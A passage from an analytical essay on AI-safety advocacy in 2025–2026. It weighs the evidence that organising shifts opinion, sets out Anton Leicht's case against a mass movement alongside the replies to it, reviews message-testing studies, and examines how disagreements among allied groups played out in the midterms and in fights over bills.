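Public support for regulating AI predated both the hack and Coxon, so neither created it. In September, a resignation that no campaign is known to have arranged made people care much more about the issue. *Go mobilize* found that trigger events had also quickly shifted European opinion on genetically modified food. Campaigners may have contributed most by being prepared, though polls can't measure the value of that. When concern rose, PauseAI could enrol hundreds of volunteers a week, ControlAI had already drafted a bill, and Nate Soares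 could answer lawmakers' questions.

Better evidence is possible, and some of it would be cheap:

- ControlAI could choose at random which lawmakers to approach first, then compare their public positions with those of colleagues still waiting for a meeting. Its present estimate, that about half of those it briefs become supporters, has no comparison group.
- Researchers could compare towns that faced similar projects and similar rises in electricity prices but differed in whether anyone ran a campaign. They would have to allow for the fact that organisers pick places where they expect to win.
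- The swing against Republicans whom AI groups attacked could be set beside the swing against similar Republicans they ignored. The Democratic wave hit both, so only the difference could be due to the attacks.
- Frequent polls with open questions would show whether people who became worried in July and September mentioned rogue AI, jobs or bills. Countries that got the same news but have no campaign groups would provide a useful comparison.

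For now, the strongest evidence that organising works comes from cases where the steps from campaign to result are visible, such as a petition that put a measure on the ballot. The evidence that organising changed national opinion is the weakest, because many things influenced opinion at the same time.

### The argument about a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht expected popular organising to do harm, because a movement would need a demand its members could hold on to for years, while good AI policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would already have been obsolete. When leaders change the demand, members tend to feel betrayed, and the movement splits. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but campaigners against AI risk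 have no similar way to see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

He also thought other causes would gradually take over the movement. Few people would join because of technical arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would recruit them through fears about jobs, inequality or the environment.

Leicht's third objection is that funding ties could make politicians distrust activists. He thinks the Senate threw out the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. A few thousand activists matter to a politician mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. If a funder turns out to have organised them, they lose that value, and politicians may start to doubt real public anger as well. The same funding ties could cancel any radical flank benefit, because moderates gain only when the public sees them as separate from the radicals. He would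 prefer narrow groups with a constituency of their own, such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

Alexander McCoy, who then led the progressive half of Humans First, answered in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever has organised. He thinks researchers' arguments can't match the industry's money unless the researchers ally with workers, parents and other groups that have some power. John Sherman said that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His own priority is extinction, but he would approach people by talking about their children or a local data centre.

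Message tests suggest that these replies are a good way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children motivated them most, while extinction came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in which extinction also came last, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious found an order that worked with both liberals and conservatives. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, then discussing the Hugging Face attack, and only then raising catastrophe. These studies measure what people say after reading or hearing a message, not whether someone who joins over a data centre will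 later care about superintelligence.

Later events have supported parts of Leicht's case. Humans First began with an AI safety charity but within months was campaigning mainly against data centres, the drift he described. Opponents also used its funding against it. But the damage did not spread as he feared, because voters' concern rose steeply in the same year and legislators of both parties kept treating that concern as real. Narrow, local groups of the kind he recommends ran the most successful campaigns of 2026. However, a 25-megawatt limit on a building in Ohio does little to make AI safe, so their success does not show that narrow groups would get safety laws.

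PauseAI US has tried a compromise. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that anyone may join for any reason as long as they support a pause. This protects the demand for a pause better than an open coalition would, but it also makes the demand hard to change, which was Leicht's first worry.

### Whether allies' divisions changed the results

Gamson found that groups which split tend to fail, but that finding concerned single organisations, so it is weak evidence about allies who were never united. The midterms are a more direct test, because two sets of groups that want stricter rules had opposite plans. Public First Action, a nonprofit with linked super PACs for each party, wants both parties to support AI safety. It got half of its money from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Two populist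 groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want AI money to become a political liability and the Democrats to become the party that resists it.

Public First and the populists never supported opposing candidates in the races Gage lists, so their disagreement did not visibly lose either side a seat. Public First's Democrats mostly won and its Republicans mostly lost, which the national wave explains better than anything the populists did. The division could do harm later, because supporters will struggle to find 60 votes in the Senate if AI regulation turns into a Democratic cause.

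Anthropic's money may have hurt Bores's campaign. Bores's supporters had wanted voters to see a legislator under attack from the industry, but Lasher could present the race as a fight between two AI companies. He said in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher also promised to protect children, jobs and the environment from AI companies, so he may vote for regulation even if he doesn't champion it as Bores would have.

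Disagreements over bills could be more serious. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, told the Hindustan Times that a bipartisan law would probably require compromises on how easily the government can shut down a model, and on whether the law covers only catastrophic risks or also liability and children's chatbots. Parents' groups would get little from a law about bioweapons, and a law about chatbots would do little for campaigners who want a ban. Anthropic's leaked draft had already put the company at odds with Encode's general counsel.

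So far, no federal bill is known to have failed because safety groups disagreed about it. A united movement would still have faced a hostile president and a Republican Speaker who wanted companies to police themselves. The industry was mainly responsible for weakening state laws. But if the Center for AI Safety's disputed allegation about Anthropic's lobbying is true, a supposed ally of the movement also helped to weaken one.

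Division did no harm in the 2025 moratorium fight, because everyone from Sanders to Bannon only had to oppose the same clause. Leicht notes that PauseAI's part was tiny compared with Bannon's. Passing a law is harder, since supporters have to agree on every clause. Carson predicts that every Democratic candidate for president in 2028 will want some kind of pause, but the winner of that election won't take office until January 2029. Any federal law before then needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
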